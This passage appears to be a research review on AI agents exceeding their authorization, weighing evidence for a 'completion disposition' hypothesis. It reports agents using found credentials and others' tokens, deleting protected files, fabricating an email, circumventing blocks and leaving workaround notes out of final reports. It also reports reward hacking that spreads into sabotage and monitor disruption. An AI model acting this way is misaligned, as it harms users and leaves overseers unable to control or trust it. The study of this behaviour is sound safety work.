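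The choice of rules greatly affects the results. In both SNARE and OverEager-Gen, an earlier benchmark from largely the same researchers, the harness mattered more than the model. But OpenHands, the harness with the highest average rate in SNARE, had the lowest in OverEager-Gen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, its rate was 42.8% in SNARE and 1.1% in OverEager-Gen.

### When nobody states the limits

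An agent can also exceed its authority when it doesn't need to do so to finish the task. Qu and colleagues designed OverEager-Gen so that an agent could complete every task within its authority. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains an old file with the only copy of some working passwords. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything in the folder. In another, a user asks the agent to deploy a program to a test server. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 searched a record of old commands, found a database password, added it to the program's settings and successfully deployed the program.

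Qu and colleagues turned off each harness's confirmation requests, so nothing outside the model would ask the user before a risky step. They then judged the agent's actions with fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules were somewhat too strict. They flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs as overeager, and human reviewers agreed about 19 of those and found no overreach that the rules had missed.

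The most informative test used 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the request. One version stated the scope of the user's consent, the other omitted that text, and everything else was identical. The table shows the share of runs in which Claude Code overreached.

| Model in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
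| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For GLM-4.6, the difference is 13 of the 76 scenarios. The increase was statistically significant for all three models, so it is not specific to one company's training.

A benchmark that spells out the limits may measure only whether an agent can follow a written rule, which would make the agent look safer than it is in real use.

### Misjudged permission

In the paired test, overreach nearly disappeared when agents were told where the limits were. This suggests that they often misjudge what they are allowed to do, because a reminder should make little difference to an agent that already knows the limits and ignores them. On this reading, the agent that deleted the old passwords thought a request to tidy up covered everything in the folder, and it would have left them alone had it known that the request didn't include them.

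During Anthropic's internal trial, Opus 4.6 needed to search a company knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found an access token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer it was using. It used the token to question an automated helper in a public channel under its user's name. Anthropic considers this irresponsible, but the user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, and a model could conclude that they extended to the token.

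The protected files in the Cornell study are a similarly ambiguous case. The user had asked for the contents of the protected file, and in one scenario the system made administrator rights available without a password. An agent might treat being denied access as a technical fault to fix, as a human assistant sometimes would. The user had authorized the agent to read the file but had not said whether it could use administrator rights to do so.

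If misjudgment were the main cause, the problem would be fairly easy to fix. Users and developers could state the limits more often, and training could reward agents for inferring them correctly. Anthropic found that instructions corrected some of the excess initiative that Opus 4.6 showed in coding, and changed Claude Code accordingly.

One good reason to doubt that misjudgment explains most of the problem is the size of the effect. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and say that the result is an upper bound. When they generated the scenarios again with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's overreach rate without stated limits was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The full benchmark of 500 scenarios varies five features at once, including how clearly the limits appear. On that benchmark, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of runs when nothing stated the limits, 12.2% when a file in the folder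 hinted at them, and 11.8% when the scenario explicitly marked something as out of scope. Differences that small could be due to chance.

The agent still overreached in more than one in ten runs after an explicit warning. Part of this rate is measurement error, because the rules produce false alarms whether or not the scenario states any limits, but error is unlikely to explain all of it. In one run, an agent in OpenHands deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete."

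The paired test also can't distinguish an agent that misunderstood what was allowed from one whose training led it to take doubtful actions unless someone has forbidden them. A statement of limits tells the agent what is allowed, but it also gives the agent an instruction that it would have to break to go further. Adding the statement would therefore improve both agents' behavior equally. The result shows that agents respond to explicit limits, but not what they had inferred without them.

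Some of SNARE's scenarios explicitly deny permission, but their results are not clearly better evidence. Every combination of harness and model that Qu and colleagues tried was flagged as overeager in four variants of a stored credentials scenario that denied permission, and also in three variants that explicitly granted it. Either the agents ignored the wording or the rules would have flagged the runs regardless of the wording. The second explanation is plausible because the rules count any added file.

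Anthropic's cases are harder to explain as sincere mistakes about permission, though each is a single incident. The model that used the GitHub token knew it belonged to another user. In another case, Opus 4.6 switched on a setting so it could use a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way, even though the setting's name included a warning that anyone who used it for other purposes would be fired.

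Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on tasks in which it operated a computer through the screen. The testers made the intended solution impossible and recorded whether the model worked around the problem without asking. Opus 4.6 did so more often than earlier models and, unlike them, continued even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) discouraged it. When a user asked it to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote and sent one based on made-up information. It also frequently used other technical means to get around broken web pages, despite instructions to use only what was on the screen.

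Most of those workarounds did not involve taking unauthorized access. The testers had also planted obvious opportunities to cheat, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely to take them than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. At least in these tests, the increase in improvisation on blocked tasks was not accompanied by an increase in credential theft.

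The evidence points to two kinds of failure. Agents guess wrongly when nobody has told them the limits, and some agents exceed limits they have been given. The first is easier to demonstrate, and it may be more common in everyday use because users seldom say what is off limits. Only the second requires a tendency to finish the task that is strong enough to outweigh an instruction.

### How often it happens in newer models

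Blocked-task experiments and benchmarks designed to provoke overreach do not show how often it occurs in normal work, but the Opus 4.6 trial gives a rough idea. Anthropic's staff used the model widely for ordinary programming, and an automated monitor reviewed about a tenth of its actions. The monitor found occasional further incidents of the same kinds, including aggressively acquiring tokens and using overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. "Occasional" does not give an exact rate, but it implies one far below 64.9%.

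Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes spent too long exploring the surrounding code before doing simple coding tasks, such as correcting three known values in a settings file. It checked its work more thoroughly than Opus 4.5 but was somewhat less efficient. Anthropic also used automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, and overeager behavior was among the most common concerns. The review found no clear case of a deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task.

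Anthropic's later assessments report little overall change. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's behavior in its alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. These assessments cover alignment in general, so overreach could have increased or decreased.

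The Cornell experiments give some reason to expect this tendency to grow with capability. Jha and colleagues found that five of the 13 behaviors they studied became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. The five included searching the computer and the web beyond the task, reading local files outside it, and getting around restrictions on websites. Setting GPT-5 to think for longer did not reduce the overall rate. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because most combinations of model and harness had only 84 error runs. Newer models also succeed more often at what they attempt, so they would overreach successfully more often even if the tendency stayed the same.

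Their pilot with Opus 4.8 is the most direct measurement of a newer Claude model. It covered four of the seven scenarios, and 53 of the 80 runs (66%) contained unsafe behavior of medium or high severity. The simple average for the other models in the same four scenarios was 83%. Opus 4.8's rate looks no better than the overall figure, but the overall figure includes two scenarios that rarely caused trouble, which the pilot left out. Opus 4.8 was also more open about its unsafe behaviors, leaving 32% of them out of its final reports.

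Half of the pilot runs used a Claude Code setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal set by the user. With this setting, unsafe behaviors rose from 39 to 52, and successful ones rose from 26 to 35. In one of these runs, a user asked for an analysis of an online data file that did not exist. The agent found that something was blocking its connection to the website, recorded this and stopped. The goal setting then prompted it to continue. It got around the block, saved the method in a memory that later agents could read, and kept looking for the file. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the note it had left in memory.

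## One disposition to finish the task as the common cause

The completion hypothesis is that outcome-based training strengthens an agent's general tendency to finish tasks, and that this tendency leads the agent both to search more than it needs to and to use access that nobody gave it.

### Two behaviors with one hidden cause

Let D be the strength of an agent's completion disposition, S the amount it over-searches and A the amount of access-grabbing. The simplest version of the hypothesis is a pair of equations:

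S = aD + noise

A = bD + noise

The positive numbers a and b determine how strongly the disposition affects each behavior. The noise stands for everything else that affects the behaviors, such as the wording of a request. The noise in S is unrelated to D and to the noise in A. D is a latent variable because nobody can observe it directly.

S and A then correlate across agents even though neither causes the other. Their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is a × b × the variance of D. Among agents with the same D, aD and bD are constant and only the unrelated noise varies, so the correlation is zero.

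In a hypothetical example with eight agents, a = 2, b = 1, and the noise is +1 or −1. S is the number of excess searches per task, and A is the number of unauthorized accesses per 100 runs.

| Agent | D | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Across all eight agents, the correlation between excess searches per task (S) and unauthorized accesses per 100 runs (A) is 0.63. But among the four agents whose disposition to finish the task (D) is 1, A averages one whether S is one or three. Among the four with D = 3, A averages three regardless of S. Training that lowered D from 3 to 1 would remove four excess searches per task and two unauthorized accesses per 100 runs, whereas a cap on searches would lower S but not A.

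Checking this on real agents would require an accurate measure of D that doesn't simply count searches or unauthorized accesses. If the measure's error varied as much as D, adjusting for the measure would lower the correlation in this example only from 0.63 to 0.47. Capability or any other hidden cause could produce the same table. S and A must therefore be correlated if the hypothesis is true, but the correlation is only weak evidence for it.

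### Overstepping from need or for convenience

The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, an agent exceeds its authorization only when it can't finish the task otherwise, so it never uses a password it happens to find while an authorized route is open. In the weak version, the agent takes the most convenient route, whether or not the user authorized it. The strong version is easier to refute, and the sales example already contradicts it, because nothing was blocking the agent when it opened the finance folder.

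Real agents behave similarly. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each designed with an authorized path that takes some effort and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. Yet on 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one of eight models succeeded without overstepping in at least one run.

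These rates are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped. Half of the trial runs came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest rate in the final test, perhaps partly because its own oversteps had helped determine which tasks were kept. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found a workable authorized path in only 70% of them. Even so, the strong version can't fully explain the results, because the agents too often overstepped on tasks they could have finished properly.

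Convenience does not explain every case either. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record the agent needs. The agent also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox, which takes more work than following the authorized path. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a richer email is more likely to satisfy the user. But if "finishing" includes anything that might improve the result, the hypothesis rules out very little.

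Training can lead an agent to break limits even when it doesn't need to. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on tasks where breaking a stated limit earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent completed jobs using its own computer and a fixed allowance of requests to an outside service. Before training, 12.5% of runs broke the limit and earned more than a compliant run could have. After training on the task reward alone, 70.8% of runs did. The agent reached the minimum goal in every run, before and after training, so it was exceeding its allowance to do more work than the task required. The weak version fits this result if the disposition is to score as highly as possible, which is broader than a disposition to finish the task.

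### Wanting to finish and being able to

D is an agent's tendency to keep choosing actions that lead toward completing the task. The share of tasks an agent completes is a poor measure of D because completion also depends on ability. An unskilled agent with a high D might try a password it happened to find and still fail to log in, while a skilled agent with a low D might finish every easy task but report back at the first obstacle.

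Cao and colleagues found that models with higher success rates generally overstepped more, but much of this correlation may reflect ability. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9% of tasks. An agent that does so little has few chances to overstep, however strong its disposition to finish the task. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a harness that separates planning from execution, its overstepping rate fell from 61% to 8%, and its success rate in the runs that stayed within bounds fell from 94% to 23%. The model was the same in both harnesses, so the fall in overstepping is weak evidence about any disposition it acquired in training.

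Among capable models, ability explains less of the difference in overstepping. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both completed about 92% of tasks, but the first overstepped in 43% of runs and the second in 61%. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overstepping across 24 combinations of harness and model settings. In their tests, GLM 5.3 completed almost everything and exceeded its authorization while doing so in up to 24.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort overstepped and still failed to finish in up to 4.9% of runs. Completion rates depend on ability as well as D, so the lack of correlation doesn't count heavily against the hypothesis. It mainly shows that researchers need a better measure of D.

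Shen's experiment separates ability from overstepping more cleanly. A second version of the model was trained on the same kind of reward, minus a penalty for any run that broke a limit. When the user allowed more requests, this version did more work than the untrained model, scoring 0.965 against 0.834. When the allowance was tight, none of its 48 runs broke the limit for gain. Training made the model better at the task and less likely to overstep, so greater ability does not have to bring more overreach.

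### The case for a shared disposition

People who build and test agents often describe overreach as an effort to finish the task. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, described the main misalignment seen in the company's internal agents as an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines overeagerness similarly and collects several developers' reports of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, speculates that the model's "excessive proactiveness" comes from training on long tasks. None of these accounts mentions excess searching, so the full hypothesis goes beyond the observations that inspired it.

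The hypothesis is attractive mainly because it explains two behaviors with one tendency. It also fits the Cornell experiments, in which blocked tasks led to a lot of unsafe behavior.

Some of Shen's results suggest that different kinds of overreach are related. One version of the model was trained only on two kinds of resource task, with no penalty for violations. On a prediction problem from a separate benchmark, it left forbidden test answers in its input data, although the untrained model had removed them. Training had not rewarded that particular behavior, but this is a single case. Restraint also carried over from one task to another. Shen trained two versions to repair software and report the results, one with a penalty for violations and one without, and tested both on allocating resources. The version trained without the penalty broke a limit for profit in 28 of 62 runs, compared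 with 17 of 62 for the version trained with it. The difference is modest and could partly be chance. The result also links only one kind of violation to another, since Shen did not measure excess searching.

The closest available comparison between gathering too much and taking unauthorized access comes from the 13 models that Cao and colleagues tested. Models that more often collected data beyond their authorization also more often used tools they were not supposed to use, with a correlation of 0.90. Adjusting for task success lowers the correlation to 0.60, which suggests that ability explains a good part of the link. With so few models, the adjusted correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.87, and five of the 13 models come from the same Qwen family. Collecting too much data resembles over-searching, but the agents had no permission to see this data, so the comparison is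 partly between two kinds of unauthorized access.

The link was much weaker at the level of individual runs, where excess data collection correlated with the other kinds of overstepping at only 0.11 to 0.15. This is less evidence against a common disposition than it looks, because a disposition that belongs to a model is present in all of its runs. It should show up mainly as a difference between models, while behavior in any single run depends mostly on the details of the task.

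Broad dispositions of this sort may exist for other behaviors. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviors related to honesty, safety and similar qualities. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next largest for 7.8%. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on most others, although self-preservation was an exception. The factor had a correlation of 0.72 with a general index of capability, so it may again partly reflect ability. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may have applied similar training to many behaviors at once, which would make the scores correlate even without a unified trait.

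*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) makes it more plausible that one internal state could affect several kinds of misbehavior. It identifies patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". Strengthening a pattern could change the model's stated preferences, and the paper reports that these patterns also influence how often the model engages in reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy. Its examples don't include excess searching or unauthorized access, however, and a pattern for desperation is not the same thing as a disposition to finish the task.

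### Longer runs, different harnesses and stated limits

An agent has more chances to overstep in a longer run. If every step carries a 1% chance of unauthorized access, whatever the agent's disposition, a run of five steps has a 4.9% chance of including at least one unauthorized access, and a run of 20 steps has an 18.2% chance. Searching can also cause access-grabbing directly, by turning up credentials that the agent would not otherwise have found, as when Claude Opus 4.6 came across the GitHub token. For both reasons, a correlation between S and A within runs is weak evidence of a common disposition, and so is the link Jha and colleagues found between long runs and unsafe ones.

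The best way to rule out run length as the reason the two behaviors occur together is to measure them on separate tasks. If the agents that search too much on trivia questions also take passwords they come across on short coding tasks, the length of the trivia runs cannot explain why they take the passwords.

Differences between harnesses are harder to explain. If D belongs to the model, a model with a high D should overreach wherever it runs. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another. That alone might only mean that some harnesses offer more opportunities or fewer checks. But *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workplaces, found that which harness brought out worse behavior depended on the behavior. Sonnet made 377 calls probing its surroundings in a harness called OpenClaw and none in Claude Code.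 When a document told agents not to amend contracts yet, however, Sonnet never amended them in OpenClaw but did so in at least 15% of runs in Claude Code.

A defender of the hypothesis can let a and b differ between harnesses, since a harness's tools and instructions determine which excesses are easy. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis less informative, because almost any pattern in a single model would fit if a and b could be chosen freely for each harness. The hypothesis would still predict that a model with a higher D should overreach more than models with a lower D in most harnesses.

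Each of the three models Lim and Neo tested was the most prone to a different excess, whereas a single disposition should have produced roughly the same ranking each time. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another AI model continue each conversation toward a chosen situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around a file's write protection, and Kimi K3 to start editing files when the user had only asked questions.

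Two of these leads may well be due to chance. The models used a colleague's credentials in only 1 to 6 runs out of 100, and in some runs the agent never came across them. At the other extreme, all three got around the file protection in 87 to 94 runs. Kimi K3's lead is more convincing, with 31 runs to the next model's 15, but the automated judge counted even edits to comments and documentation. Three models are too few to reject a shared disposition on this evidence.

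A follow-up test is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Lim and Neo repeated the protected-file situation with an explicit rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 runs, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. The three models had behaved almost identically without the rule, so a difference in D alone is unlikely to explain why they responded differently to it.

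The obvious repair is to add a second quantity, R, for how much weight an agent gives to limits:

A = bD − cR + noise

Shen's penalty seems to have raised R and left D largely intact. When the user granted a larger allowance, the penalized model used it in 93.8% of runs, compared with 68.8% for the untrained model, so it had not lost its drive to get work done. On new tasks where the approval rules changed partway through, models trained with and without the penalty both did all of the work, but those trained with it completed 89.1% of runs without a violation, compared with 53.1% for those trained without it.

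Adding R weakens the predicted link between searching (S) and unauthorized access (A). Since nobody forbids unnecessary searches of the public web, R should have little effect on S. In the example with eight agents, A has a variance of 2. If unrelated differences in R added 3 to that variance, the correlation between S and A would fall from 0.63 to 0.40. A developer could also reduce unauthorized access by raising R, without making the agent search less.

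### Two unpriced behaviors without a shared trait

The main alternative to a shared disposition is that the agent learns the two behaviors separately, which requires no assumption beyond the learning rule. Training reinforces extra searches because they occasionally correct an answer, and it would reinforce opening unauthorized files for the same reason, since the reward penalizes neither. In this explanation, the two habits are unrelated except that the same training process produced them.

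The reward developers use to score runs doesn't penalize excess searching or unauthorized access, but that doesn't show that a single trait in the trained agent drives both behaviors. If a company reimburses every expense without looking at the receipts, spending on both taxis and hotels will probably rise. Even so, the employees who take the most taxis won't necessarily book the most expensive hotels, and a limit on taxi fares won't necessarily bring down the hotel bills.

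Separate causes can even produce the same correlation. Let T be the amount of outcome-based training an agent has had, and let p and q be the rates at which training reinforces searching and access-grabbing:

S = pT + noise

A = qT + noise

These equations have the same form as the earlier pair, with T in place of D. If the D column in the table of eight agents had recorded units of training instead, every number would be the same, including the correlation of 0.63. But T, unlike D, describes an agent's history. Among agents with identical training, separate causes would leave no correlation, whereas a disposition could still vary and produce one. Charging for searches would lower p but not q, so unauthorized access would continue as before.

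Evidence that outcome rewards ignore these problems does not favor either explanation, because both depend on it being true. *RLVP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that settles a billing dispute but phones the customer outside business hours, which has no effect on whether the dispute is resolved. On command-line tasks, a small model trained only on outcomes committed an average of 3.71 violations per run. Adding a penalty for violations reduced this to 0.66 with the same success rate. Developers can evidently penalize a behavior that the outcome reward ignores, but the result does not show whether penalizing one behavior would change another that remained unpenalized.

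The separate-causes explanation requires agents to encounter opportunities for unauthorized access during training, since training can only reinforce what an agent tries. These opportunities need not be common. In one of Shen's experiments, only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, but after 128 rounds of training, 97.9% of test runs on the outside-service task included a violation when the limit applied. Anthropic's review of the Opus 4.6 training transcripts showed that agents do overreach during training.

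Shen's transfer results are harder to explain with separate causes, because restraint learned on a repair task should not affect an independent habit of overusing resources. But both tasks stated a limit and offered a reward for breaking it, so the model may have learned to respect stated limits in general. Unauthorized access would then be a single habit across many tasks, and over-searching, which usually breaks no stated limit, would still have its own cause.

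## A learned habit of acquiring as the cause

If unauthorized access comes from a habit of acquiring that agents learn by searching, then training an agent only on search should make it more likely to take access that nobody gave it. This training would not have that effect if excess searching and unauthorized access had separate causes.

### From documents to credentials

The process begins when outcome rewards make searching more common, and the evidence for this step is good.

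Training then favors acquiring for its own sake. A model could follow the rule "search when the evidence might change the answer" or the simpler rule "search". The two rules differ only on questions where more evidence wouldn't change the answer, and on those questions both earn the same outcome reward.

Finally, the tendency extends from documents to credentials, permissions and computing power. This requires the model to treat all of these as similar, and a simple formula shows how much depends on that:

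pull toward taking an item = usefulness + (s × h) − r

Usefulness is how much the item seems likely to help with the task, and h is the strength of the habit with documents. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how much the model treats the item like a document. The number r is the model's reluctance to cross a limit, which is zero for an ordinary web page. The agent takes the item if the total is above zero.

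Suppose h is 0.4. A web page that adds nothing still has a pull of 0.4, so the agent opens it. For a password that adds nothing, let r be 0.3. If the model treats passwords like documents (s = 1), the pull is 0.1 and the agent takes the password. If s is 0.5, the pull is −0.1 and the agent leaves it alone. If s is zero, the habit has no effect on access, even if the agent searches far too much.

An agent opens a quarterly report and a file of passwords with the same command, and both return text. This gives some reason to expect that a habit of running that command would extend to secret files, even if the model had no general notion of acquiring things. Obtaining administrator rights or extra computing power takes different commands and may return nothing worth reading, so the habit would have to be more abstract to extend to these.

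The account is also better at explaining why an agent takes things than why it uses them. A habit of acquiring might lead an agent to copy an access token into its notes. But Claude Opus 4.6 used another person's GitHub token to submit the change its user had asked for, and the token's usefulness for that task is enough to explain why.

### Testing for a habit

A behavior can be frequent without being a habit. Animal researchers test for habits with a method called outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson pioneered in the early 1980s. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of research on how rats learn mazes, describes a common version. A rat first learns to earn food, for example by pressing a lever. The experimenter then pairs the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, and later lets the rat press the lever again. If the rat stops pressing, its behavior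 was goal-directed, because it had been pressing for the food. If it keeps pressing, it has a habit, which in this sense is a behavior that persists after its result has lost its value.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that the rat must not press the lever while the food is losing its value, and that no food arrives during the final test. Otherwise the rat could learn from new experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

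Repetition can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Adams found that rats stopped responding for devalued food after moderate training but not after extensive training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reproduces this result in a computer model. Reinforcement learning is also very repetitive, which would seem to favor habits. However, many other studies found that actions did not become habitual even after extensive training, so an agent may search many times in training without forming a habit.

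*Predictive representations* (2024) recounts that theorists connected this distinction to reinforcement learning in 2005. They proposed that goal-directed behavior comes from a model-based system, which predicts what each action will lead to, and that habits come from a model-free system, which learns only how much reward each action has brought. GRPO is model-free in this sense, but the agent it trains need not act out of habit, because a language model can read that a search is pointless and act on that information.

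*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to run the test. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. In the sales example, the analyst could tell the agent that $41 million is confirmed and that no other document matters. A goal-directed agent would then answer, while one with a strong habit would keep opening files. Telling the agent is easier to arrange, but the result is harder to interpret because the agent might take the statement as an order to stop.

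### Keys and chests

An experiment that predates current language-model agents shows how an agent can keep collecting things after they stop being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play a maze game with keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by reaching it, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and is rewarded only for opening chests.

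The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with four keys and eight chests, for example, every key is worth a reward, so an agent that collects keys and opens the chests it comes across will do well. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

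These detours made the chests worth less, because the training method discounts later rewards. If each step reduces the value of a future reward by 1%, a 30-step detour for a useless key cuts the value of the next chest to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of what it was. During training, though, it hardly mattered whether the agent valued keys or chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of the same game, notes that in most mazes with three keys and ten chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them earlier than it should but still opens chests. In most mazes with ten keys and three chests, the same agent makes long detours.

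Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to pursue keys because they collect keys more often than they open chests. Something similar could happen in search training, where almost every search returns something but a correct answer comes at most once per run. If the training questions are hard enough that more evidence usually helps, a model has few chances to learn when it doesn't.

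The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that collects more of a useful thing than it can use, even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. It does not show that the tendency spreads to other things. The surplus keys looked just like the useful ones, and no rule prohibited taking them. Langosco and colleagues did not run a devaluation test, and they acknowledge that other learned goals might explain the behavior in their experiments. The agents were small networks that saw only the screen, so nobody could tell them that the extra keys were worthless.

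In another of their games, agents trained with a coin always at the end of the level learned to run to the end, and they ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Variety alone doesn't seem to be enough for search training, because a needless search doesn't lose the reward as running past a coin does. Adding questions that the model can answer from memory therefore doesn't teach it to stop searching unless searching lowers the reward.

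### Narrow training that spreads

Language models can apply what they learn on one kind of task to very different ones. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that they also behaved badly in response to unrelated requests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when the insecure code came with an educational purpose. The second comparison is more informative because the model was still learning to write insecure code.

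That work trained models to imitate examples, whereas a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The researchers gave models information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to the earlier training text. They then trained the models on tasks from Anthropic's production training where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Outsiders could not check the result directly because neither the models nor the tasks were public.

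In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat. Over five training runs, the rate of cheating reached nearly 100%, and misalignment rose along with it. Misalignment did not rise in models trained on a version of the tasks that prevented cheating. In one misalignment test, which is closely related to acquisition, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules. This gives the model a reason to invent a violation.

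In other runs, Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Whether cheating leads to broader misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on what the model associates with cheating.

They also tried to change that association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model then described cheating favorably, but once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had not seen the documents. These runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

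Creating a new association was easier. After training on about 19,000 documents that described cheating models as judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Without the documents, learning to cheat did not meaningfully change those answers.

The UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The institute trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the methods, but only the Olmo models did when they had to rely on synthetic documents. The table shows the most misaligned of the prompted runs and every synthetic-document run in which a model learned to cheat.

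| Model | Source of the methods | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
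| Olmo 32B | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment came from one or two tests, and GPT-OSS 120B's misalignment increased very little with the prompt alone. Olmo 7B's high scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the model drifted slightly toward misalignment even when trained on tasks that prevented cheating.

These studies make transfer plausible in general, but they offer little support for transfer from searching to access. Cheating and writing insecure code are treated as bad conduct in the text that models learn from, and the effects of training on them spread mainly to other bad conduct. Searching public pages for an answer is not usually treated that way. If the framing of a behavior determines where it spreads, ordinary search training should be closer to the harmless comparisons, which did not spread. For a learned habit of acquiring to explain unauthorized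 access, models would have to associate gathering evidence with gathering access. Writing about computer intrusion connects the two, since intruders search systems for passwords, but nobody has shown that search training draws on that connection.

### Instrumental goals during training

Researchers can also look for a general tendency to acquire by testing whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue instrumental goals more often. These are intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help with almost any final goal. An increase would not by itself be evidence of a habit, because the model might still be seeking the resources to complete its task. A decrease would count against the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes models more acquisitive.

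*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive stages of training. Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios, and another model judged whether each response showed behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking computer systems or deceiving people.

| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental behavior |
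|---|---|
| After imitation of example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% in the final model. The peak is uncertain because two judges agreed on only 55% of responses at step 200, though they agreed on 88% for the final 7-billion-parameter model.

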